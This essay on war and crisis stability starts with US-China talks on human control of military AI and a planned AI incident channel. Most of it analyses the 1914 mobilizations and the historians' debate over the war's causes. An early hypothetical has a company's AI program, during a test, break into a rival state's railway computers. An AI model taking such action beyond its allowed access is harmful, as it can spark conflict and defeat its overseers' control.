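Some researchers want to extend these measures to artificial intelligence, which armies use to pick out targets and advise commanders. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed steps including an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft modelled on the 1972 naval accord. If a drone makes a dangerous pass, the other side cannot tell whether somebody ordered it or the software failed. Rules of behaviour at sea or in the air would help because both sides can see whether the drones follow them.

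A promise about decisions inside a headquarters is much harder to check. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for "super intelligence"). In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

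Inspectors near Minsk could count tanks, but no inspector could tell whether a general had weighed a machine's recommendation or only approved it. The word "major" also lets each government decide which operations the promise covers. A government that planned to automate its decisions could make the same promise without changing its plans, so the promise should do little to change a rival's expectations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. He added that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war.

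The two governments have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is more like the hotline. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House announced it on 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, along with a regular dialogue whose next round was due by November. Trump's remarks were lukewarm. Before the summit he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* quoted him telling reporters afterwards that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

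According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, Bessent said on 10 November that each government would use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious AI incidents. He said the two would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The channel was still a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

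Suppose that during a test, a Norland company's AI program breaks into the computers that run Surland's railways. Surland's staff would have to consider the possibility that Norland was crippling Surland's mobilization before an attack. A call from Norland saying it was an accident would help somewhat, but an attacker would say the same to gain a few hours. Norland would be more convincing if it also sent the means to shut the program down, because an attacker would not want to give that away. So a channel for such warnings will do more good if the two sides agree beforehand on what technical details a warning should contain.

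Norland's government can send such a warning only if the company tells it what happened. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that this is the weakest part of the American and Chinese plan. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created, is working on ways to report incidents but cannot make companies use them. The Chinese government has far more power over its companies, but it divides the oversight of AI among several agencies and has no specialised centre for AI safety. If the company keeps quiet, Norland's officials will honestly tell Surland that they know nothing about the break-in, but Surland may not believe them, because an attacker would say the same thing.

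## Mobilization plans and the July crisis of 1914

In July 1914 Europe's governments had no hotline, no inspectors, and no obligation to notify their neighbours of troop movements. They learned about one another's armies from ambassadors, spies and newspapers, and their war plans left them little time to check what they heard.

### Moving an army by rail

The armies of continental Europe depended on reservists. A young man served a few years as a conscript, then went home to his farm or factory, but he could be recalled long afterwards. When his government mobilized, he reported to a depot, collected a uniform and a rifle, and joined a regiment that took the train to the frontier. Mobilization could multiply an army's strength in about two weeks.

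Moving one German army corps, some 40,000 men with their horses and guns, took 6,010 railway wagons in 140 trains. Staff officers set the track and hour for each train long in advance, because a train that stopped in the wrong place would delay all those behind it. Once ministers had signed the order to mobilize, they could not easily change the timetable.

A country that mobilized late would meet the enemy with part of its army still at the depots. During the crisis General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that once Germany had begun, every 24 hours' delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, collects similar estimates from other capitals, most of them in days and some in hours. He adds that a head start gives an advantage only if an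 army can gain it secretly, it changes the balance of forces, and that change lets the army take or hold valuable land.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It could assemble its army in about two weeks, and its planners thought that Russia, with its long distances and fewer railways, would need about six. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of staff until 1906, proposed to use this time to send nearly the whole army through Belgium to defeat France, then move it across Germany by train to meet the Russians. The planners assumed that France would attack anyway once Germany was busy in the east. They also thought that France was close enough for a quick victory, and that Britain could not land enough troops in time to matter.

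The route passed Liège, a Belgian fortress city with a vital railway junction. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, had dropped plans to march through the Netherlands as well, so two armies had to squeeze past the city. He wrote that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège. The Germans also needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to surprise the Belgians before they could prepare a defence. Special units would invade as soon as Germany mobilized, long before the rest of the army had assembled.

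Germany had no plan for mobilizing without attacking, but other countries could mobilize and wait. During the Balkan crisis of 1912, Austria-Hungary and Russia both kept extra troops near their common border for months and sent them home the next spring. According to Van Evera, the German army kept its planned attack on Liège so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it. German diplomats therefore could not warn other governments how little time they would have once Germany mobilized.

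### The cult of the offensive

The German plan made sense only if attacking was easier than defending. Most European officers believed it was, a belief Van Evera calls the cult of the offensive. Recent wars had given them good reason to doubt it. Entrenched defenders had shot down much larger numbers of attackers in the American Civil War and the Boer War, and again when Russia fought Turkey in 1877–78 and Japan in 1904–05. Machine guns and barbed wire had since made trenches stronger, and railways let a defender bring up reserves faster than an invader could advance on foot.

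Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed that better firearms helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000.

Foch forgot that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders lie in trenches. Suppose one bullet in 100 hits a man in the open, one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench, and the crossing takes ten minutes. At one shot a minute, the attackers lose about 100 men. At ten shots a minute, they lose more than 900, nearly half their force, while the defenders lose about 150.

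Officers who saw that firepower favoured the defender found other reasons to attack. French and British writers thought that attacking raised soldiers' morale enough to make up for enemy fire. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular author, conceded that defence was stronger on the battlefield but held that the attacker had the advantage in a war as a whole.

Jack Snyder, an American political scientist, published an article on the same subject in the same issue of *International Security*. According to a reader's notes on it, *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), Snyder agreed with Jervis that the weapons of 1914 should have kept Europe stable, and he blamed the armies' plans to attack for the general fear of invasion. Snyder's book *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) examines French, German and Russian planning and attributes the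 mistake of planning to attack largely to the armies' needs as organizations. Attacking lets an army follow its own plan instead of responding to the enemy's. In his lecture notes, Van Evera adds that armies have to justify the money and years of service they demand, and that few civilians know enough to contradict them.

Van Evera derives five dangers from a belief in easy conquest and finds all of them in 1914.

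| When leaders think attacking is easy | Van Evera's example from 1914 |
|---|---|
| They pursue more aggressive aims, because conquest looks cheap and safety scarce | Germany's search for a larger empire to protect itself |
| They see more to gain by moving first, so preemptive war becomes likelier | Russian and French preparations, and the attack on Liège |
| They worry more about small shifts in strength, so preventive war becomes more tempting | German fear of the Russian army after 1917 |
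| They take more risks in diplomacy and confront rivals with accomplished facts | Austria's ultimatum to Serbia and quick declaration of war |
| They keep more secrets | The Liège plan, which kept Britain from seeing that German mobilization meant war |

This is a long list for one cause to explain. Van Evera admits that German leaders sometimes used security as a pretext for expansion they wanted for other reasons. He answers that the public found the security argument convincing, which let those leaders pursue expansion whatever their real motives.

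### A war that governments thought inevitable

According to Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, every great-power government feared that a major European war was bound to come in the near future. The idea was common in Germany and is the subject of Mommsen's (1981) essay *The topos of inevitable war in Germany in the decade before 1914*. Bethmann Hollweg wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

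Russia's rearmament programme seemed to indicate when this war would come. The Great Program of 1913–14 aimed to enlarge the peacetime army by 40 percent, and its officer corps by 29 percent, over four years. Russia was also building railways towards the German border, which threatened Germany's plan to defeat France in about six weeks. If the new railways cut Russia's mobilization from six weeks to three, the Russians would have three weeks to advance through eastern Germany before the main German army returned.

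The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, recalled after the war that Moltke had told him in May 1914 that Germany would no longer be a match for its enemies in two or three years, and had asked him for a policy that would provoke a war soon. On 18 July, Jagow wrote to one of his ambassadors that he did not want a preventive war, but that if a conflict offered itself, Germany "ought not to shirk it".

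Germany had helped to create the threat it feared. After 1912 it enlarged its army because, Kaiser Wilhelm II explained, its existence was at stake. Russia and France responded by expanding their own armies even more, which alarmed Moltke. In February 1914 an intelligence report from Russia's Kiev military district warned that Germany had begun to accustom its soldiers and public to the idea of an inevitable war with Russia. The Russian army took this fatalism as evidence that Germany would attack.

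Some French and Russian leaders also thought it might be better to fight sooner than later. According to a review on the international history site H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds numerous parallels between their thinking and Germany's. But Mombauer points out that the same powers had settled several crises in the preceding years through conferences and mediation. The belief that war was inevitable had existed for years without causing a war, so it cannot by itself explain why this crisis led to one.

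### The ultimatum and the first preparations, 23 to 27 July

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria its support on 5 July, even if that meant war with Russia. Two days later Austrian ministers, who suspected Serbian officials of involvement in the murder but had little proof, decided to provoke a war with Serbia by making demands it would have to refuse. They expected no immediate attack from any great power. Leopold von Berchtold, the foreign minister, argued that Russia's policy made war with Russia unavoidable in the long run, so Austria should deal with Serbia first.

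The Austrian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Vienna had waited until the French president was leaving St Petersburg, so that French and Russian leaders could not discuss it in person.

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, concluded from the text of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia that war was unavoidable. Russia's ministers met on 24 July. Germany was not mobilizing, and they had no evidence that it was. They expected Austria to invade Serbia. Sazonov feared that if Serbia fell, Bulgaria would be next, and Germany would end up controlling Constantinople and threatening southern Russia. The ministers advised Serbia not to resist an invasion. They decided to ask Vienna for more time and to seek the Tsar's permission to mobilize if necessary.

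On 25 July Serbia accepted almost all the demands, but the Austrian minister left Belgrade, as his instructions required. That afternoon the Russian army began telegraphing orders for a "period preparatory to war", which took effect early on 26 July. These measures brought troops back from summer camps and readied the frontier districts. Mombauer describes them as a partial mobilization of four districts, while Van Evera treats them as a smaller step and dates the partial mobilization to 29 July.

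The extent of Russia's secret preparations mattered to Berlin. The French ambassador reported that they included the Warsaw and Vilna districts, which faced Germany. Russian generals saw this as a precaution in case Germany joined Austria, but German officers could not distinguish it from the first stage of an attack. They received their first reports early on 26 July, and by 4 p.m. on 27 July German intelligence was sure that Russia had begun preparing for war.

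On 26 July, before war was certain, Moltke drafted a demand that Belgium let German troops pass through, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last war.

France also began preparing on 25 July, and its generals soon received a false alarm. The French ambassador in Berlin had written on 21 July that Germany could take its first preparatory steps without attracting attention, and that he believed it had done so. For unknown reasons, the dispatch did not reach Paris until 28 July. Joffre concluded that the Germans had been preparing unnoticed for at least seven days. Germany did not take its first preliminary measures until 29 July.

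### Partial or general mobilization, 28 to 30 July

Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, although its army would not be ready to invade for about two weeks. The German ambassador in Vienna explained that the declaration was meant to forestall any attempt at mediation. Austrian guns shelled Belgrade the next day, and Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, counts this as the start of the fighting.

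Russia replied by announcing a partial mobilization against Austria alone. Sazonov wanted to show that Russia meant its warnings, and he feared that Austria was mobilizing near the Russian border as well. Austria had secretly mobilized there in 1912 without the Russian army noticing, and the army was determined not to let that happen again. German officials had also encouraged Sazonov to think that Germany would accept a partial mobilization.

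His generals then told him that no plan for a partial mobilization existed. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, said that starting an improvised one would make a general mobilization impossible. According to Macmillan's *The Mood of 1914*, politicians across Europe relied on military experts for such advice. Van Evera suspects that the Russian generals exaggerated the difficulty. He thinks they had probably never planned a partial mobilization because they considered it dangerous. They expected Germany to fight beside Austria and to welcome a war before the Great Program was complete.

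On 29 July Sazonov warned the German ambassador, Friedrich Pourtalès, of the coming partial mobilization. Pourtalès called this a "grave mistake", according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. Germany also warned that it would mobilize in response. In Berlin, Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg that German and Austrian mobilization would inevitably bring in France, according to *The First World War*.

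Berlin intended the warning to restrain Russia, but in St Petersburg it made a German attack look more likely. That evening Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization, but after a telegram from the Kaiser he cancelled it and allowed only a partial one.

The next day Alexander Krivoshein, the minister of agriculture, warned Sazonov that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe". Sazonov told the Tsar that Germany might be completing its preparations in secret. A Berlin newspaper reported that Germany had mobilized, which German officials denied. *On This Day*, a page that reproduces a British wartime chronology, suggests that they delayed the denial until the Russian ambassador had telegraphed the news, but a chronology written by Germany's enemy during the war is weak evidence of German motives. The Tsar gave way, and the army ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July.

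When Russia gave this order, it knew that Austria was shelling Belgrade and that Germany had threatened to mobilize, but not that German mobilization would begin with an invasion of Belgium. Sazonov seems to have believed that Russia could mobilize without Germany finding out at once. He was astonished the next morning when Pourtalès arrived at the ministry with one of the red posters calling up the reservists.

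The Russian forecast may still have been correct. Van Evera thinks Germany decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, the general mobilization could have caused the war by itself but was not necessary for it. The Russian step that mattered would then be the partial mobilization, which Sazonov had taken partly because he expected Germany to tolerate it.

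### Germany mobilizes, 31 July to 4 August

The German government heard rumours of the Russian mobilization order late on 30 July and received reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning. At 1 p.m. it ordered preliminary mobilization. Bethmann Hollweg expected a Russian invasion if Germany fell behind in mobilizing. He told one of his ambassadors that East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy.

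The Tsar had assured the Kaiser that Russian troops would take no provocative action while negotiations with Austria continued. The Russian army could wait at the border for weeks, but Germany's plan depended on beating France before the Russians were ready. At 3:30 p.m. Bethmann Hollweg sent Russia an ultimatum, quoted in Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, saying that Russia's measures had compelled Germany to proclaim an imminent danger of war. He did not explain that German mobilization meant beginning to fight. The Italian historian Albertini, cited by Van Evera, thought Sazonov still believed that German mobilization could leave room for talks.

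On 1 August Germany declared war on Russia, and both Germany and France ordered full mobilization. For a few hours a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the result would be a disorganized mob without supplies. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment in 1913. Like Yanushkevich, Moltke probably exaggerated the difficulty of a change he opposed, but he too had left himself no alternative.

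Van Evera dates the invasion of Luxembourg to 1 August, while Mombauer dates it to 2 August. On the evening of 2 August, Germany presented Belgium with the demand that Moltke had drafted a week earlier. In it, Germany justified the march by claiming that France was about to attack through Belgium. The expectation of attack was a pretext, since Moltke wrote the draft before France had called up its reservists.

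Germany declared war on France on 3 August, arguing that France might attack from behind while Germany fought Russia and that Germany could not let France choose the moment. German planners did believe this. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany that day.

### What a head start was worth

Mobilizing in secret gained the powers very little. Van Evera calculates from the dates of orders and intelligence reports that governments usually detected signs of an opponent's preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. He puts the greatest possible head start at two to four days. By Joffre's estimate, a German head start of that length would have lost France 20 to 48 miles of territory, which was painful but far too little to bring the Germans to Paris.

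Some generals were calmer. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia, because it would still finish first. Events also suggest that Germany could have safely waited in the east. Two Russian armies invaded East Prussia in mid-August, and a single outnumbered German army destroyed one of them at Tannenberg by the end of the month.

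Governments feared losing time, but they also wanted to look like the victim. This limited how far they would go to gain a military advantage, according to 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an incident that would make it seem the aggressor. Van Evera himself calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure", and preventive in part. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, goes further and denies that German leaders attacked because they feared that others would move first. There is also strong evidence that some German leaders welcomed the risk of war. Bethmann Hollweg later described his approach as a "policy of utmost risk", according to Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969).

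Fear of being late therefore cannot explain why Austria attacked Serbia or why Germany encouraged it, but it does help explain how their local war spread. Russia prepared against Germany as well as Austria because its generals expected a German attack and thought a slow start would be fatal. German generals felt the same about Russia, and responded by invading Belgium and France. Van Evera believes that if Europe's leaders had understood the strength of the defence, the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have been a minor, soon-forgotten disturbance. This is speculation, but the order of events supports the narrower claim that fear of being late turned a Balkan crisis into a general war. Austria did not declare war on Russia until 6 August, when German troops were already attacking Liège.

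## Did fear or choice bring war in 1914?

Historians who doubt that fear spread the war in 1914 mostly accept the order of events. They disagree about what the leaders wanted when they gave their orders. The argument often merges three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Leaders mobilized and attacked because they thought the other side was about to, and that coming second would be ruinous.
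- German leaders fought in 1914 because they expected Russia to be too strong for them by 1917.
- German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and would have fought for it without either fear.

### Fischer and the meeting of December 1912

In two books, published in German in 1961 and 1969, the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer made the case that German ambition led to war. The first drew on a memorandum of war aims that Bethmann Hollweg approved on 9 September 1914, when a German victory seemed near. The memorandum proposed to cripple France for good, push Russia back from the German border, make Belgium a vassal state and bring central Europe's economy under German leadership. Fischer argued that these aims continued the "world policy" Germany had followed since the 1890s, and that the July crisis linked the two.

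Fischer's later book, *War of Illusions*, traced the decision for war to a meeting on 8 December 1912, now known as the "war council". The Kaiser called it after a sharp British warning. Moltke told him that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz said the navy needed another year and a half, and the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to wait. That period ended in June 1914, the month Germany opened the enlarged Kiel Canal to its biggest battleships and Franz Ferdinand was shot.

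The timing looks incriminating, but Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting, and Admiral Georg von Müller, who was, wrote in his diary that the result was practically nil. Fischer claimed that the chancellor then came to support a pro-war policy and wanted to prepare the nation psychologically. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg reexamined the memorandum Fischer cited. In it, Bethmann Hollweg wrote that the army's and navy's new proposals were at first glance "entirely unfeasible" and insisted that the public learn nothing of any preparations.

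Germany also made little economic preparation for a great war after the meeting. The historian Niall Ferguson estimates that it was spending about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces on the eve of the war. Nearly all historians have given up the idea that the decision for war was made at the meeting. In 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed that it was, although his book *War of Illusions* refers to "the decision in favour of a war".

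Trachtenberg found similar problems with Fischer's evidence for July. Fischer quoted Bethmann Hollweg as telling Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that its mobilization was unlike those of the western powers. Bethmann Hollweg was talking about Russia's partial mobilization and summarizing the excuse that Sazonov had given the German ambassador the day before. Without that context, the remark sounds like an admission that Germany seized on Russia's general mobilization as a pretext. Fischer also summarized Jagow's letter of 18 July as saying that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come, so Germany had better fight now. Jagow actually concluded that Russia was not ready and would therefore probably stay out of a war between Austria and Serbia.

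Fischer's defenders also cite the mood in Berlin. A Bavarian attaché saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the War Ministry on 31 July. But Moltke, who had wanted the war, predicted that week that it would ruin European civilization for decades, and his adjutant recalled that he wept. A Russian attaché noticed "unconcealed joy" in the French general staff on 30 July. Officers on both sides were pleased, so their mood is weak evidence of why their governments acted.

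The memorandum of September 1914 remains strong evidence of what German leaders wanted once they thought they were winning, but it is much weaker evidence of why they went to war five weeks earlier. Trachtenberg remarks that a man's heavy smoking and bad heart are irrelevant if he died in a plane crash.

### Did the statesmen lose control?

A popular alternative to the view that ambition caused the war is that nobody chose it. In *The Guns of August* (1962), the American writer Barbara Tuchman described heads of government who tried to back away at the last moment while "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg disputed this in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990–91), arguing that the timetables were real but that the statesmen understood them. A minister who ordered a step knowing that it would probably lead to war was therefore making a choice.

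His strongest evidence is about Germany. About a week before Russia's general mobilization, Bethmann Hollweg said that if war came, it would come from a hasty Russian mobilization, and that Germany could then hardly sit and talk because it would have to strike immediately. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, spoke of the "advantage of time" that Germany would lose by waiting.

Russian leaders also knew they were taking a risk, or they would not have hidden their preparations. A Russian military document of November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July 1914 the French government advised the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that after the meeting of 24 July the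 war was already decided.

Knowing that mobilization is dangerous is different from knowing that it makes war certain. If Albertini was right, Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, still thought a mobilized Germany might negotiate, partly because the Liège plan was secret. Trachtenberg's argument is therefore stronger for the German chancellor, who knew that Germany would have to strike at once, than for Sazonov, who had to guess.

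Trachtenberg's argument still allows fear a large role in causing the war. Russia's ministers chose general mobilization because they expected a German attack. Trachtenberg disproves only the version of the fear account in which railway timetables left the politicians no choice.

He also describes a German reaction that complicates any account of preparations leading to war. Until 29 July German leaders thought Russia was bluffing. When Bethmann Hollweg learned of Russia's partial mobilization, he changed course and, at about 3 a.m. on 30 July, told Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement because Germany would not be dragged "into a world conflagration". Grey had meanwhile offered to secure satisfaction for Austria if it accepted mediation. On 31 July he promised that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences.

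Russia's preparations produced the first serious diplomacy of the crisis, as a deterrence theorist would expect. But they also persuaded German generals that each day's delay was making their position worse, which fits the spiral theory. Trachtenberg thinks nobody could have predicted which effect would prevail. He blames the outcome partly on timing, because the Russians moved too fast with their army, the British moved too slowly with their diplomacy, and the Germans showed no real interest in a settlement until the end.

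### Expecting a long war

Van Evera's account depends on European leaders having overestimated the advantage of attacking, a belief he links to the expectation that wars would be short and decisive. Lieber rejects both claims for Germany. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and did not misjudge modern warfare.

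Moltke's pessimism is well documented. In 1905 he predicted that a war with France alone would be long and tedious and would exhaust Germany even if it won. Some general staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French as the Schlieffen Plan required. In May 1914 the Austrian chief of staff asked what Moltke would do if the attack in the west failed and the Russians advanced in the east. Moltke shrugged and said, "I shall do what I can."

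Lieber's claim that the Schlieffen Plan was not a blueprint for quick victory is harder to accept. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, German planning under Moltke still aimed at a quick, decisive victory in the west, and Moltke went on with the plan even though he doubted that such a victory was possible.

Snyder replied to Lieber's criticism in an exchange between the two in the same journal, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). Defensive realism is the theory that states mostly seek security and become aggressive chiefly when attacking looks easy or waiting looks dangerous. Moltke's doubts weaken Van Evera's version of the theory more than Snyder's, which blames the armies' needs as organizations. Snyder titled one of the chapters on Germany in his 1984 book "The 'Necessary' Is Possible". An officer who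 believes that only a quick victory can save his country has a reason to plan for one, even if it is unlikely.

Germany's conduct does not neatly fit a belief in either a short war or a long one. Moltke, the chief of staff, talked too pessimistically for a government sure of a short war, yet Germany had not stockpiled food and raw materials as a government sure of a long war should have. The German historian Stig Förster, who did much of the work on Moltke's pessimism, finds the combination close to crazy.

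Lieber has therefore weakened the claim that German generals went to war because they expected to win quickly, but he has not shown that they did so to dominate Europe. Leaders who choose a war they expect to be ruinous must either badly want what they could win or fear the consequences of not fighting even more than the war, and Moltke's remarks in the spring of 1914 suggest that he feared those consequences.

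The dispute matters beyond 1914 because theorists of war have relied heavily on this case. According to a reader's notes on Lieber's article, *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), scholars from the late 1960s to the 1980s looked to the years before 1914 for parallels with the Soviet-American arms race. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on a case that helped inspire it. If the spiral model fits 1914 well, that is partly because scholars designed it to fit that case.

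### What each government wanted

In a 1990–91 article, Levy made the question more exact by asking how each government ranked the possible outcomes. In his account, German leaders most wanted a local war in which Austria crushed Serbia, and least wanted a world war with Britain against them. They persisted for so long because they counted on British neutrality.

The American political scientist Dale Copeland uses the same method in his reply to Trachtenberg in the 2017 forum but reaches a harsher verdict. His two rankings for Germany, from best to worst, show where he and Trachtenberg differ.

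| | Trachtenberg's Germany, as Copeland reads him | Copeland's Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local war in the Balkans | Continental war with Austria's support |
| 2 | Negotiated peace | Local war in the Balkans |
| 3 | Things stay as they are | Negotiated peace |
| 4 | Continental war with Austria's support | Things stay as they are |
| 5 | Continental war without Austria's support | Continental war without Austria's support |

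The government in the left-hand column risks a general war to get something else, but would rather back down than fight one. The government in the right-hand column wants a general war, provided that Russia gets the blame and Austria fights.

Copeland says any explanation has to account for why Berlin held Austria back during the Balkan wars of 1912–13 but pushed it forward in July 1914. He argues that Germany had not finished its preparations in 1913. That February Bethmann Hollweg wrote to Vienna that it would be a grave error to use force when there was a prospect of settling the conflict later on better terms. Moltke wrote that a European war must come sooner or later, but that the Slavs had to be the aggressors.

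The other puzzle is why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it could fight there. Copeland thinks Berlin wanted to stop Austria and Russia from reaching a settlement. He quotes a German official who let slip on 31 July that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down. The next day, when the Kaiser halted the advance in the west after the mistaken report from London, Moltke exclaimed that all they needed now was for Russia to back down too.

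Some of this evidence can be interpreted differently. Moltke had just heard that his life's work was cancelled, and may have spoken in exasperation. Copeland also relies on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's secretary, who recorded on 8 July that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its enemies. Copeland infers from this that war was the first choice. But the July entries survive on loose sheets, and some historians suspect that Riezler reworked them after the war.

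Other evidence suggests that Germany did not rank continental war first. The historian John Röhl, one of Fischer's strongest supporters, cites a diary according to which the Kaiser's advisers agreed on 5 July that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. And a government that ranked continental war first would have had no reason to send Vienna the telegram of 30 July, except for show. Copeland and Stephen Schuker, the forum's other critic of Trachtenberg, attribute Berlin's delays largely to its need to place the blame elsewhere. They may be right, but their reading is hard to refute because they can take both German belligerence and German restraint as signs of the same plan.

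### The case against France, Russia and Serbia

Fischer studied one government, and most historians who have since studied the others blame Germany less. The best known is Christopher Clark, whose *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) describes statesmen who believed one-sided stories about themselves and their rivals. He argues that Austria had real reason to fear Serbia, where leading politicians wanted Austrian territory. He also thinks Russia's preparations of 24 and 25 July "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war".

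The German historian Stefan Schmidt found that French leaders had been urging Russia to be firm. President Raymond Poincaré was dismayed to hear that Russia had advised Serbia not to resist an invasion, and called the advice an abdication. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, told his government on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion. On 6 August, after the war had begun, Poincaré worried that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because Germany would then stay as powerful as ever and threaten France again.

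Trachtenberg takes this as evidence that the French too were thinking "better now than later". Snyder has suggested something similar for all the continental powers, and he and Levy debated it in *Everyone's Favored Year for War* (Levy and Snyder 2015). The idea is strange because a shift in power that hurts one side should help the other.

Copeland resolves the paradox by distinguishing preventive war from the choice of a state that is sure its enemy is about to attack. Such a state may prefer to fight at once, beside its allies, rather than be picked off alone. He argues that France and Russia were in this position. Russia's rearmament would not be complete until 1917, so both had good reason to wait if Germany had let them. Most of the evidence that France was eager for war dates from the last days of July or later, which fits his argument. Schuker adds that talk of preventive war in Paris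 and St Petersburg came mainly from soldiers, who had little power there.

Russian bravado is also a poor guide to Russian intentions. In November 1912 the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told the prime minister that war was unavoidable and that starting it soon would be profitable. During the July crisis he again took a hard line in official meetings, but made sure through private channels that Sazonov knew how weak the army was.

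Few historians in the 2020s argue that Germany had planned the war since 1912, but few absolve Berlin and Vienna, which chose a war with Serbia in early July and accepted the danger of a larger one. Historians still disagree about how much Russia and France contributed, and whether German leaders hoped for a continental war or only risked it. In 2014, a reviewer of the centenary books called Fischer's thesis "almost dead". Copeland replied that it was dead as an account of German domestic politics but alive as an account of preventive war. 1914-1918-Online notes that every consensus on the subject has proved fragile and short-lived.

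### How much can expectation explain?

The strongest support for the claim about fear of a first strike would be a document in which a leader says he would wait if he could be sure the other side would too. Krivoshein's 30 July warning of catastrophe comes close for Russia. The nearest German equivalent is Moltke's memorandum of 28 July, in which he wrote that the military situation was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable for us" as Russia and France prepared. Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976 that Moltke had good intelligence to support this. An order fixing a date for the attack before any reports of Russian preparations arrived would refute the claim for Germany. Moltke drafted the demand to Belgium on 26 July, the day the first such reports came in, so the draft is consistent with either fear or choice.

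If Russia had taken no military steps until Austrian troops crossed into Serbia, in about the second week of August, Germany might well have waited too, since Bethmann Hollweg held his generals back until Russia ordered general mobilization. Grey's offer would then have reached Berlin in time to matter. On this reading, the expectation of war explains why the war spread but not why it started.

The evidence that Germany feared Russia's future strength is better. Besides what Moltke told Jagow in the spring, there is Bethmann Hollweg's admission in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later. By 1918 he had reasons to shift blame onto the army, and the historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that he thought this way in July 1914. If minutes from early July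 showed that he expected Germany's position to improve, they would settle the matter in the historians' favour.

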